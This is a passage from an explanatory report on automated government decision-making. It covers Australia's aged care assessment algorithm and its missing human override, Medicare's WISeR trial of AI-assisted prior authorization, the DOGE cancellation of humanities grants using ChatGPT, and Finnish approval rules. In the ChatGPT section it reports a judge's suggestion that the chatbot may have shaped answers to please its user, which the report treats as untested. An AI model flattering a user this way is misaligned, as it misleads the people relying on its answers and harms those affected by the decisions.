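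The officials who wrote the guidance may not have made the decision behind it. When senators asked who had removed the override, Pugh said the decision was "made by government". The Medical Republic dates the decision to the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, though the answer it quotes about the budget concerned the choice to use an algorithm at all. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) describes a last-minute change to the Rules. Neither account names a person who made the decision. If the earlier date is right, the department spent 2025 telling assessors about an override that ministers had already decided to remove. If the later one is, a major change went through within months, without consultation with providers or consumer groups.

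Lynda Henderson, who represented the Older Persons Advocacy Network on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal. She said the group had intended to include assessors' notes and adjustments. HelloCare (2026) reported that Peter Willcocks, a consumer representative on the government's advisory panel, compared the tool to Robodebt and argued that its purpose was to reduce spending. The same article quotes assessors who likened the process to "Russian roulette", including one who had resigned in protest.

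The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said in March 2026 that the tool was "doing a good job". When a radio interviewer asked whether a human could override it, he talked about data collection and appeals, then said, "An algorithm is just a process". He later said he was "not satisfied" with how the tool set priorities, and he ordered a review of that part.

### Wrong answers and wrong results

The department mainly defended the tool by saying that its results depend on what assessors enter. After the Guardian reported complaints about the tool in February 2026, a spokesperson said the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first". Pugh similarly told the Senate that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". The independent MP Monique Ryan replied, in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, that an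 assessor's input might be right and the output "entirely wrong".

Suppose the tool gives level 3 to a man whose assessor is convinced he needs level 5. She may have entered a wrong answer about whether he can wash himself. Or the fact that worries her may appear only in her written notes, which the algorithm does not use. Assessors use those notes to write the support plan, but by then the algorithm has set the funding. Every answer may also be correct, but the equations may give too little weight to his combination of problems.

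The department's argument applies only to the wrong answer about washing. An assessor blamed for the notes or the equations would be in what Elish called a moral crumple zone. Even some wrong answers may be partly due to how the department runs assessments, because about 24 per cent take place by telephone, where the assessor cannot watch someone try to stand up.

For months, assessors also struggled to correct their own mistakes. The department told delegates in its October 2025 guidance to request a correction within 42 days of the decision. But the software locked the answers once an assessor finalised an assessment, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. The correction procedure may have covered only the approval, not the answers it was based on. HelloCare described a formal review, which could take 90 days, as the older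 person's only option.

From 29 June 2026, delegates could return an assessment for the assessor to amend and run through the algorithm again. Delegates would see both the original and new results, and HelloCare reported that the assessor's manager would choose the more appropriate one. Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the tool, called this "a potential workaround" that spared the department from admitting there was a problem.

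The change gave someone a choice, but only between two results from the same algorithm. It also created an incentive to distort the answers, because an assessor who is sure that the man needs level 5 can now get him there only by changing his answers until the program assigns that level. His file would then describe a frailer man than the one she met, and later readers could not easily tell a correction from a disguised override. If she could override the level openly, the answers would stay accurate and the file would record who changed the level and why.

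### What the reviews changed

An older person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. By the Senate hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests since November. It had finished 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent.

In *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, Liao counted 989 requests by early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous arrangements. The department had finalised 606 of them. It had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes total 541, leaving 65 finalised requests unexplained.

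The department changed the decision in about 22 per cent of finalised cases. Among the 224 requests that ended with a decision being affirmed or changed, it changed 59 per cent. That is a poor result for a system that is supposed to be consistent, although people with strong cases were probably more likely to ask for a review and persist with it.

Neither percentage measures how often the algorithm is wrong. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if numbers since then have been similar, only a tiny share of people sought a review. Some people with good grounds for a review may not have requested one. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that families feared a review might lower their funding. The figures also do not show whether decisions were changed because answers were corrected or for other reasons, so they cannot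 settle the argument over inputs.

### Consistency and its costs

The department had reasons for wanting less discretion. Pugh told the Senate that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs received very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 per cent of home care package approvals were at level four, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the figure reached 60 per cent. That gap seems too wide for differences between local populations to explain all of it.

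Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent home care funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people may leave money unspent when they cannot find a care worker.

Limited aged care funding also affects fairness, because when one assessor is generous, somebody else may wait longer. Unrestricted overrides could bring back the old differences between regions and would probably favour people whose relatives know how to argue. Fixed rules also let the department correct a mistake for everyone at once. If the equations give too little weight to dementia, the department can change them, which would be much easier than retraining thousands of assessors to weigh it consistently.

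But a mistake in a fixed rule also affects everyone the rule applies to. Open Forum warns that the algorithm may systematically provide less funding than experts would and underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs. Such mistakes may also come to light slowly. The tool repeatedly failed to identify the urgency of motor neurone disease, a fatal condition that can progress quickly. The government did not announce a separate priority pathway for people with the disease until 3 June 2026, seven months after the new system began. People with other illnesses that progress quickly still had to rely on the general rules.

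Overrides could have revealed that problem sooner. If delegates in several states had rejected results for people with the same disease and written down why, the department would have had a list of cases to investigate. Instead, its officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged an outcome.

A limited override would address much of the concern about consistency. The department already had a screen for entering reasons and a plan to compare how organisations used it. It could have allowed departures in unusual cases and questioned any organisation that made far more of them than others. That would cost more than a fixed rule, and some generous assessors would get past the checks, but the person who signs for a level could refuse one they believe is wrong.

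### The Ombudsman and the Senate

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners called for human oversight and accessible review (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). HelloCare reported that critics objected because the Ombudsman would examine complaints about the tool but not the algorithm.

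The Ombudsman's report of 26 October found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The critics were partly right about the limits of the investigation. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so the finding concerns the lack of a way to correct errors.

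The department cited its 2023 trial and the 2024–25 assessments, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The report also said the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, the official who wrote about the missing equations had said that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair. Anyone who has a regression equation can easily check it, but the department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman was not yet sure that experts could use that information to reproduce people's results.

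The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. Opposition senator Anne Ruston had already introduced a bill with a similar aim. It would let qualified assessors vary the result using their clinical judgement, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to seek a reassessment. The Ombudsman's proposal gives the power to change a result to the official who legally makes the decision, while Ruston's bill extends it to the assessor who met the applicant.

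The Senate passed Ruston's bill, but it had not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no authority to replace the system's decisions. Around mid-year, the government had offered a narrower escalation route for complex cases where the funding did not seem to match the person's needs. According to Liao, assessors could change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still made the final decision. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the escalation route "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates involved and a clearer way to appeal.

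The department only noted the Ombudsman's recommendation and pointed to its escalation process. As of December 2026, the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

### Rules for other agencies

In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended general safeguards for automated decisions. It proposed a legal framework that would let people seek review of these decisions and read plain-language explanations, and let experts examine the published rules and algorithms (recommendation 17.1). It also proposed a body to monitor and audit the decisions (recommendation 17.2). The government accepted both recommendations, and in 2024 it consulted on a framework for all federal agencies. In October 2026, the Ombudsman found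 that the health department had complied with neither recommendation in aged care.

Other agencies have had the opposite problem, with software ignoring a discretion the law required. In 2025 the Ombudsman found that an employment department system had automatically cancelled job seekers' payments when an official was supposed to consider each case first, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. Officials had wrongly assumed that the part of the department that drafted the law also knew how the system worked. A requirement that software follow the law would have helped those job seekers, but it would do little for an aged care applicant because the aged care Rules themselves removed the discretion.

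In *What if the computer is wrong*, a report on a visa applicant's complaint, the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to accept that an automated output could be wrong and to be ready to check it. Checking is of limited use if the delegate who finds a mistake has no power to act on it.

The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, may raise this problem on a larger scale. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the scheme's move towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget from an assessment of their needs. A 2026 bill for the scheme provides for computers to make "evaluative determinations". Australia's older deeming provisions work best for decisions that follow from facts and arithmetic, such as whether someone's income is below a limit. An evaluative determination involves weighing considerations against one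 another, and if a computer does this, someone must have set the weights beforehand.

In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to put both Royal Commission recommendations into law for all Commonwealth departments and agencies. It would require them to disclose where they use automated decisions, provide human oversight and an override for high-risk ones, and give people a right to fast review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Chaney accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people. She objected that the government's aged care fix covered only results that were "clearly incorrect", and only one program. A wrong result near the boundary between two levels might not meet that standard, even though it could deprive someone of several hours of care a week.

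The Information Commissioner found that only 4 of 23 agencies disclosed their use of automated decisions. A disclosure duty will take effect on 10 December 2026, before any of these powers. Amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what kinds of personal information those programs use. The duty also applies when a program does something substantially and directly related to a decision that a person makes, so it should cover the IAT even though a delegate signs the decision. But a department can meet the duty with a general description, without publishing its equations or telling an applicant how the program reached level 3.

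## AI review of treatment requests in Medicare

In part of US Medicare, the contractors who pay claims have to accept decisions by private technology companies, which use AI and earn money when their refusals stand. An official in Australian aged care similarly has to accept the level that a government program calculates.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people and some disabled people. Private insurers that cover Medicare patients often require doctors to get approval before treatment, but the government's own plan, Original Medicare, rarely required it, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

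On 1 January 2026, CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year trial of AI review of treatment requests in Original Medicare. A CMS fact sheet lists one company for each of the six states in the trial: Cohere Health for Texas, Genzeon for New Jersey, Humata Health for Oklahoma, Innovaccer for Ohio, Virtix Health for Washington and Zyter for Arizona. The trial began with 13 services, including epidural steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis.

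CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency chose services with a history of fraud and overuse and left out emergency care. CMS has a reasonable case for checking these services, because an unnecessary implant can cause pain or infection, and a doctor who bills for each procedure has a financial reason to do more.

### From the doctor to the refusal

A doctor can either request approval in advance or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. A request goes to the company directly or through a Medicare Administrative Contractor, the private insurer that processes Medicare claims in the region. The company's software and clinical staff compare the patient's records with Medicare's coverage criteria. The company should normally decide within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health, according to CMS's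 *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025, last updated May 2026).

CMS wants software to approve requests automatically "wherever possible". A refusal, which CMS calls a non-affirmation, requires review by a licensed clinician who works for the company handling the request, and the company issues the refusal itself. CGS, Ohio's claims contractor, tells doctors on its page *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* that Innovaccer will "issue affirmation or denial decisions".

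CMS says in its answers to common questions that a clinician, "not a machine", makes any recommendation against approval. But in the guide, it says the clinician reviews the request to "confirm that it does not meet Medicare coverage criteria", which suggests that the software may already have proposed a refusal.

### Who holds the authority

The claims contractor still formally approves or denies payment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how much of that power the contractor kept. If the company has refused approval and the doctor treats the patient anyway, the contractor must deny the claim. If the doctor never asked for approval, the contractor must follow the company's review of the claim.

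GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. In the notice, CMS waived legal provisions that might have restricted who could carry out prior authorization. The transfer therefore has a written source, but it gives authority to a company rather than a named official.

CMS's parent department replied that the notice was only guidance, that its models were voluntary and that the coverage criteria had not changed. GAO answered that companies could choose whether to take part, but doctors in the six states largely could not. It also thought that a new decision-maker with different tools and a financial interest in the result could reach different decisions even under the same criteria.

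GAO found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect, but the finding did not stop the trial. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A House committee had approved a ban on funding WISeR, but that bill stalled. As of early December 2026, WISeR is running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December.

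### What a refusal is worth

CMS pays claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays WISeR companies a share of the spending they prevent. For each qualifying refusal, CMS takes the average Medicare spending on the service in that area, subtracts a percentage for savings that contractors were already making, and pays the company 25 per cent of the remainder, adjusted for quality.

Suppose the average is $8,000 and contractors previously denied 10 per cent of such claims. The company earns nothing for an approval but can earn 25 per cent of $7,200, or $1,800, for a denial. It receives the full amount if its quality score is at least 85 per cent, $1,710 if the score is between 60 and 84, and $1,620 if it is lower.

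According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, several rules discourage wrongful refusals. A company receives only one payment per patient for a given service and covers the cost of reviewing every resubmission. It loses the payment if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal. CMS audits decisions for accuracy and can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payments or remove a company from the trial.

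These rules best deter a company from refusing a request when the doctor will persist. If the doctor gives up, the refusal still counts as a saving. In the example above, if a wrongful refusal costs the company $150 in extra staff time, the company makes money on average when more than one doctor in twelve gives up. The quality adjustment is also small. A company that fell from the highest band to the lowest could recover the lost income with about 11 per cent more paid refusals. Removal from the trial would cost far more, but CMS would first have to discover the wrongful refusals.

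CMS also planned to start exempting reliable doctors from review in July 2026. Doctors would qualify once they had submitted at least ten requests and the company had approved 90 per cent of them. The company's own decisions therefore help determine which doctors become exempt, and it earns nothing from refusing an exempt doctor's request.

### One refused request

Suppose a doctor asks to implant a nerve stimulator in Ray Tolliver, who is 78 and has chronic pain. The company reviewing the request refuses it because Tolliver's records do not show that he has tried other treatments.

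| Step | Who could explain the refusal | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The software finds that the request does not meet the criteria | The company, if it keeps the software's output | The company's clinician |
| The clinician confirms the refusal and the company sends a letter | The clinician, and the company through its letter | The company, if the doctor resubmits |
| The doctor resubmits and asks to speak to a clinician | A company clinician with expertise in the condition | The company, normally as a result of the call |
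| The doctor implants the device anyway and submits a claim | The company; the contractor can only point to its refusal | Nobody at this stage, because the contractor must deny the claim |
| The doctor or Tolliver appeals | The company, which must supply its supporting documents | The reviewers in Medicare's ordinary appeals process |

The doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary, but cannot appeal the refusal. An appeal is possible only after the doctor has implanted the device and the contractor has denied the claim. Before the operation, the doctor has to give Tolliver a notice that Medicare is not expected to cover it. If neither of them can risk the cost, the operation won't happen and there will be no claim to appeal. Nobody outside the company would then examine the refusal unless a CMS audit happened to include it. CMS tells doctors to take questions about individual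 decisions to the company, and tells patients to ask their doctors.

The letter must explain the refusal in detail, but CMS does not require it to name the clinician or describe what the software found. Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice* records a webinar at which someone asked the company to prove that a physician was involved in denials by giving the name, specialty and time of review. Virtix replied that its calls with doctors were live and that doctors were "welcome to ask our physicians for their background and specialty". Asking would identify the physician on the later call, who may not be the one who confirmed the refusal.

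### Refusals and delays in the released records

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about WISeR. It published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 others in October, including the companies' contracts and applications, internal status reports and doctors' complaints.

EFF reported that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These refusals were not necessarily errors, because CMS had chosen services it suspected doctors of overusing, and companies can refuse requests because documents are missing. Doctors also had until late July to resubmit some of the requests from those months, so a count in March could not show how many refusals would stand.

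Early approvals in Ohio are also hard to interpret. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software would not be complete or fully tested in time. Since CMS would not delay the start, the company planned to approve every request until the software was ready, calling this "the only path available". Approvals made under that plan would not show whether Innovaccer's review was accurate.

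Ohio doctors still complained of long waits. In March, one reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that goes on a claim. The contractor creates that number, but when a request goes directly to the company, the company must first notify the contractor. The complaint alone does not show whether the company or the contractor caused the delay.

Another request in the released status reports went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. The Office of Sen. Cantwell (2026) wrote that more than 100 patients were waiting at the University of Washington Medical Center, and described a man who took an opioid every day while he waited. The survey was small, and hospitals benefit from faster approvals, but the internal reports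 also record missed deadlines.

CMS had not released comprehensive data by June, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026). *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reported that lawmakers wanted to know how many decisions had been overturned, how long patients had waited and what audits had found. EFF's accounts of the records give no figures on appeals. A June 2025 planning document shows that CMS had considered adding cancer treatment and air ambulances in later years. A delay of weeks would be much more dangerous for those services.

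### CMS's complaints and the companies' replies

Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about failures in their work. On 6 February it told Genzeon that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Three weeks later it wrote to Zyter after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others and had met the deadlines by 28 February. It called the problems technical and said they had not affected clinical review. Even if clinical review was unaffected, a doctor who had not received a letter would not know what to correct before trying again.

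CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer because its online portal was still not working after an extension, and threatened to withhold payments. In March, CMS told Virtix that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters and that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions. CMS also required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

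The October release contained no written reply from Innovaccer or Virtix. In a public statement, *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, Virtix Health promised faster and "clinically sound" reviews and said it would help resolve problems "whether they sit with us or elsewhere in the process".

The letters show that CMS could detect late decisions and missing paperwork, partly because doctors complained. A wrongful refusal would be harder to notice if the refusal notice were complete and sent on time. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish whether anyone lost necessary care.

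### What CMS can inspect

Companies must send CMS data for each quarter and keep the documents that support their decisions in case of an appeal. When they review a claim after treatment, they must also send the contractor a log of the medical review. For requests made before treatment, the guide requires them to send the decision, the tracking number and "other relevant data elements", but does not mention a log.

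An auditor could judge whether a refusal was correct from the patient's records and the coverage criteria. To find out how the company reached the decision, the auditor would need the software's recommendation, the version in use and the time the clinician spent on the file. The guide does not specifically require companies to keep any of this information, although their contracts may require more. Without it, CMS could confirm that a clinician had signed a refusal but would struggle to tell whether the clinician had considered the case independently.

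EFF had asked for any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or hallucinations (false statements generated by an AI system). EFF's list of the records it has received includes applications from 66 companies and contracts for monitoring and evaluating WISeR, but no such tests. CMS is still releasing documents, so it may have tests that it has not yet released. Questioning witnesses under oath helped the Michigan plaintiffs learn how their state's contractors had shaped MiDAS, but a request for an agency's records does not allow such questioning.

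## Humanities grants judged with ChatGPT

In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), many of them after asking ChatGPT whether the project related at all to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The NEH is a federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and exhibitions. President Trump had created DOGE within his executive office that January to cut spending.

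Several scholarly associations sued, along with the Authors Guild and seven people who had lost grants. Unlike the doctors and patients affected by WISeR, they could question the officials under oath. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them without a trial. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and testimony.

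### From prompt to letter

Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson must normally wait for a recommendation from a council of 26 private citizens. The agency rarely cancelled grants. Adam Wolfson, who later became acting chairman, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations in about two decades at the agency, and in the examples he remembered, the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

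Early in 2025, Trump ordered agency heads to end grants connected with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Michael McDonald, then acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to find grants that might be cancelled.

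Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met McDonald on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "equality", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

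The question was so broad that almost anything could count. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a whaling museum that had described its planned exhibition as "inclusive".

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. She cited no test of this, and ChatGPT answered "no" for some projects. The words "at all" and the missing definition could explain many of the strange answers.

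Fox pasted the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the lists to McDonald. About 1,477 grants were on the lists to cancel, and DOGE kept only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep. But only 1,057 of the cancelled grants had been marked as DEI, so a "no" did little to prevent cancellation. McDonald said the aim was to get as close as possible to a "clean slate" after the Biden years. DOGE might therefore have cancelled many of the same grants without ChatGPT, which mainly supplied a written reason for each one.

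DOGE staff also drafted the cancellation letters, and Fox sent them from an email address outside the NEH's system. The letters ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald", which McDonald testified he had not typed. One version, dated 1 April, attributed the cancellation to the president's agenda and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. It also claimed that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had broken them.

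Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. According to her complaint, the NEH had required her to take a year's leave to write it. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before the leave was due to begin.

### Whether McDonald decided

An office-holder can lawfully adopt a list someone else prepared, and the government argued that McDonald had done so, making the decisions with DOGE's advice. It could hardly argue that DOGE had made them, since no statute gives DOGE power over NEH grants and Trump's orders assign its teams an advisory role. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

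Some of the evidence supported the government. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". His own staff had begun the review, and he appears to have accepted the aim of starting over. Cavanaugh described "recommending" the final list to McDonald and pushing him to agree on a plan, which suggests that DOGE at least wanted his consent.

In an email on 1 April, McDonald asked Fox to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the request. When lawyers showed Wolfson the email, he conceded that it was "hard to reconcile" with McDonald having the final say.

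The day before that email, Fox had told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure, and called the message a "time pressure tactic". Other NEH officials also thought DOGE was in charge. Christopher Thornton, the director of research programs, wrote that DOGE had terminated the fellowships and that "this was not an agency decision".

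McDonald had seen the rationales, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written them, and he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. When lawyers showed him examples, he disagreed with several. For instance, he did not think that digitising African American newspapers from California was a DEI project. He also could not explain why DOGE had kept a grant for new entries in an encyclopedia of Virginia while cancelling others that concerned inclusiveness.

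McMahon took McDonald's inability to explain the choices as a sign that he had not made them. This is weaker evidence than the email, because an office-holder who approves a long list prepared by staff may be unable to explain individual entries a year later. The ministers who approved Robodebt, for example, had dozens of other proposals to consider. But someone who is free to adopt or reject a list can take items off it, and McDonald tried to take items off and failed.

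She concluded that the documents contradicted McDonald's testimony so thoroughly that there was nothing for a trial to settle. She called his name on the letters "a fig leaf" and held that DOGE had acted ultra vires, meaning beyond any power the law gave it.

The ruling leaves open how much review would have made the list McDonald's own. The case would have been harder if he had read the rationales and struck out the ones he found unconvincing, and DOGE had accepted his changes. Even then, his approval might not have made the cancellations lawful, because McMahon read the statute as giving nobody the power to revisit awarded grants in bulk for ideological reasons.

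### Free speech and discrimination

The other two findings would stand even if McDonald had chosen every grant himself. The first concerned free speech. McMahon held that NEH grants support the recipients' own speech, so the government cannot withdraw them because it dislikes the views expressed. The government had argued that it does not have to pay for every kind of speech. She agreed that Congress may limit what a program funds, but it had placed no such limit on the NEH, and the statute tells the agency to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities. She also found that cancelling grants because they dated from the Biden administration penalised people for a perceived political association.

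The government also suggested that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Fox could not have predicted each answer, and that kind of unpredictability led Matthias to describe a responsibility gap. But the answers were one or two sentences long, and Fox could have checked them before using them.

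The second finding was that the government had discriminated by race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. The government denied using these characteristics to select grants and said it was pursuing merit and reducing waste. McMahon found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects.

Fox's keyword list was direct evidence for this finding, since he chose the words himself. ChatGPT's explanations should be treated more cautiously, because a chatbot's stated reason may not reflect what produced its answer. ChatGPT answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and no for a program in which veterans and other people in West Texas discussed literature about war. This contrast is suggestive but not conclusive evidence, because the two descriptions also differed in other ways.

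ChatGPT had marked a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, as DEI. Fox testified that he agreed because the documentary was "focused on a singular race". He also testified that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race.

The plaintiffs' discrimination claim was narrower than their others. The American Historical Association's *Memo of law in support of motion for summary judgment* (2026) applied it to "many" of the cancellations, whereas the claim about DOGE's authority covered them all. McMahon cited a list of the grants for which the scholarly associations claimed discrimination, but in her final order she declared the whole mass termination unlawful on all three grounds. She did not decide whether the cancellations were also arbitrary under the statute governing agency procedure,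 because that would not have changed the outcome.

The government had also argued that the lawsuit was really a contract dispute and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. McMahon disagreed. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds, but did not order it to pay anyone. Grantees who are still owed money may need to bring a separate case.

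The NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The scholarly associations had also challenged the agency's staff cuts and program closures, but McMahon dismissed those claims in 2025. The associations appealed that ruling in August 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

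### How the prompts came to light

McMahon was not persuaded at first that DOGE made the decisions. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, she thought the plaintiffs were likely to succeed on the free-speech claim but had not yet shown that they were likely to succeed on the claim about authority. She did not yet have detailed evidence of DOGE's role or know that ChatGPT had been used.

The government's first official record of the decision contained 27 documents, all from the NEH. None showed who had selected the grants or how. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. About 3,700 more documents followed, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath.

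The spreadsheets were unusually good evidence because Fox had kept the project descriptions, his question and ChatGPT's answers together. The lawyers could see what he had asked and how little information he had supplied. They could also compare files to trace the answers into the list he sent to McDonald. The emails showed that McDonald had objected, and the testimony established that DOGE had ignored him and that nobody there had read the applications.

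Saving the answers mattered because nobody could have reliably recreated them later. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day, and companies update their models. McMahon's ruling does not identify the version of ChatGPT that Fox used.

Some messages were missing. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and the scholarly associations asked McMahon to penalise the government for failing to preserve them. She criticised the officials' record-keeping but refused, because the associations had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone meant to keep evidence from them.

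Fox testified that he had used Signal only for coordination, and Cavanaugh that he had sent DOGE's leaders limited updates, some of which also survived in his email. McDonald said he did not recall any substantive discussion of the cancellations on Signal. Their accounts may be accurate, but there was little evidence to check what they said about the deleted messages. If McDonald had not put his objection in an email, the dispute over who decided might have depended on those accounts.

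## Written approval rules in Finland and Canada

The lawyers in the humanities case could reconstruct DOGE's decisions largely because Justin Fox happened to keep his question and ChatGPT's answers. Finland and Canada rely less on chance because both require agencies to document an automated system before it decides real cases. Finland put its rules into statute in 2023 and limited what a program may decide. Since 2019, Canada has used a directive, an instruction from the centre of government to its departments, which requires more of a department when a system could do more harm.

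### Why Finland needed an official to hold responsible

Finnish officials are personally responsible for the legality of what they do. Under section 118 of the constitution, a person whose rights an official has violated can demand the official's punishment and claim damages. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, the state's immunity from prosecution also protected its officials.

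Personal liability is hard to apply to a tax decision that no official has seen. Maija Sakslin, the deputy parliamentary ombudsman responsible for tax matters, ruled on 20 November 2019 that the Finnish Tax Administration's automated procedure lacked a sufficiently precise basis in law and left officials' accountability unclear. In a statement on a later tax bill, the Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland (2022) noted that Sakslin had also raised the need for rules across public administration.

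The Constitutional Law Committee, a group of members of parliament that checks bills against the constitution, raised similar concerns in 2018 and 2019 while examining bills for other agencies, including the immigration service.

If Parliament had copied Australia's deeming provisions, a court would have struggled to find negligence in an agency head who had never seen the case and had no reason to distrust the program. Liability works better when it attaches to something a person did, such as writing a rule, approving it or ignoring reports of errors. In a government study of civil servants' liability, Mäntylä, Karjalainen and colleagues reached the related conclusion that modern administration, with its automation and outsourcing, seems to need more precisely defined duties.

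### The deployment decision

Finland's parliament approved the general legislation on 23 February 2023, and it took effect on 1 May. Agencies had 18 months to bring existing automated processes into line, according to Varma, a private pension insurer that also had to comply.

Finland's Administrative Procedure Act determines which cases a program may decide (Finlex, 2003). An agency must first work out whether a type of case calls for individual consideration. If no such consideration is needed, the program may decide alone. If it is needed, an official can settle the points that require judgement and leave the rest to the program. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, describes this as an officer verifying and approving those points in advance. The program must follow rules that a person has written based on the law.

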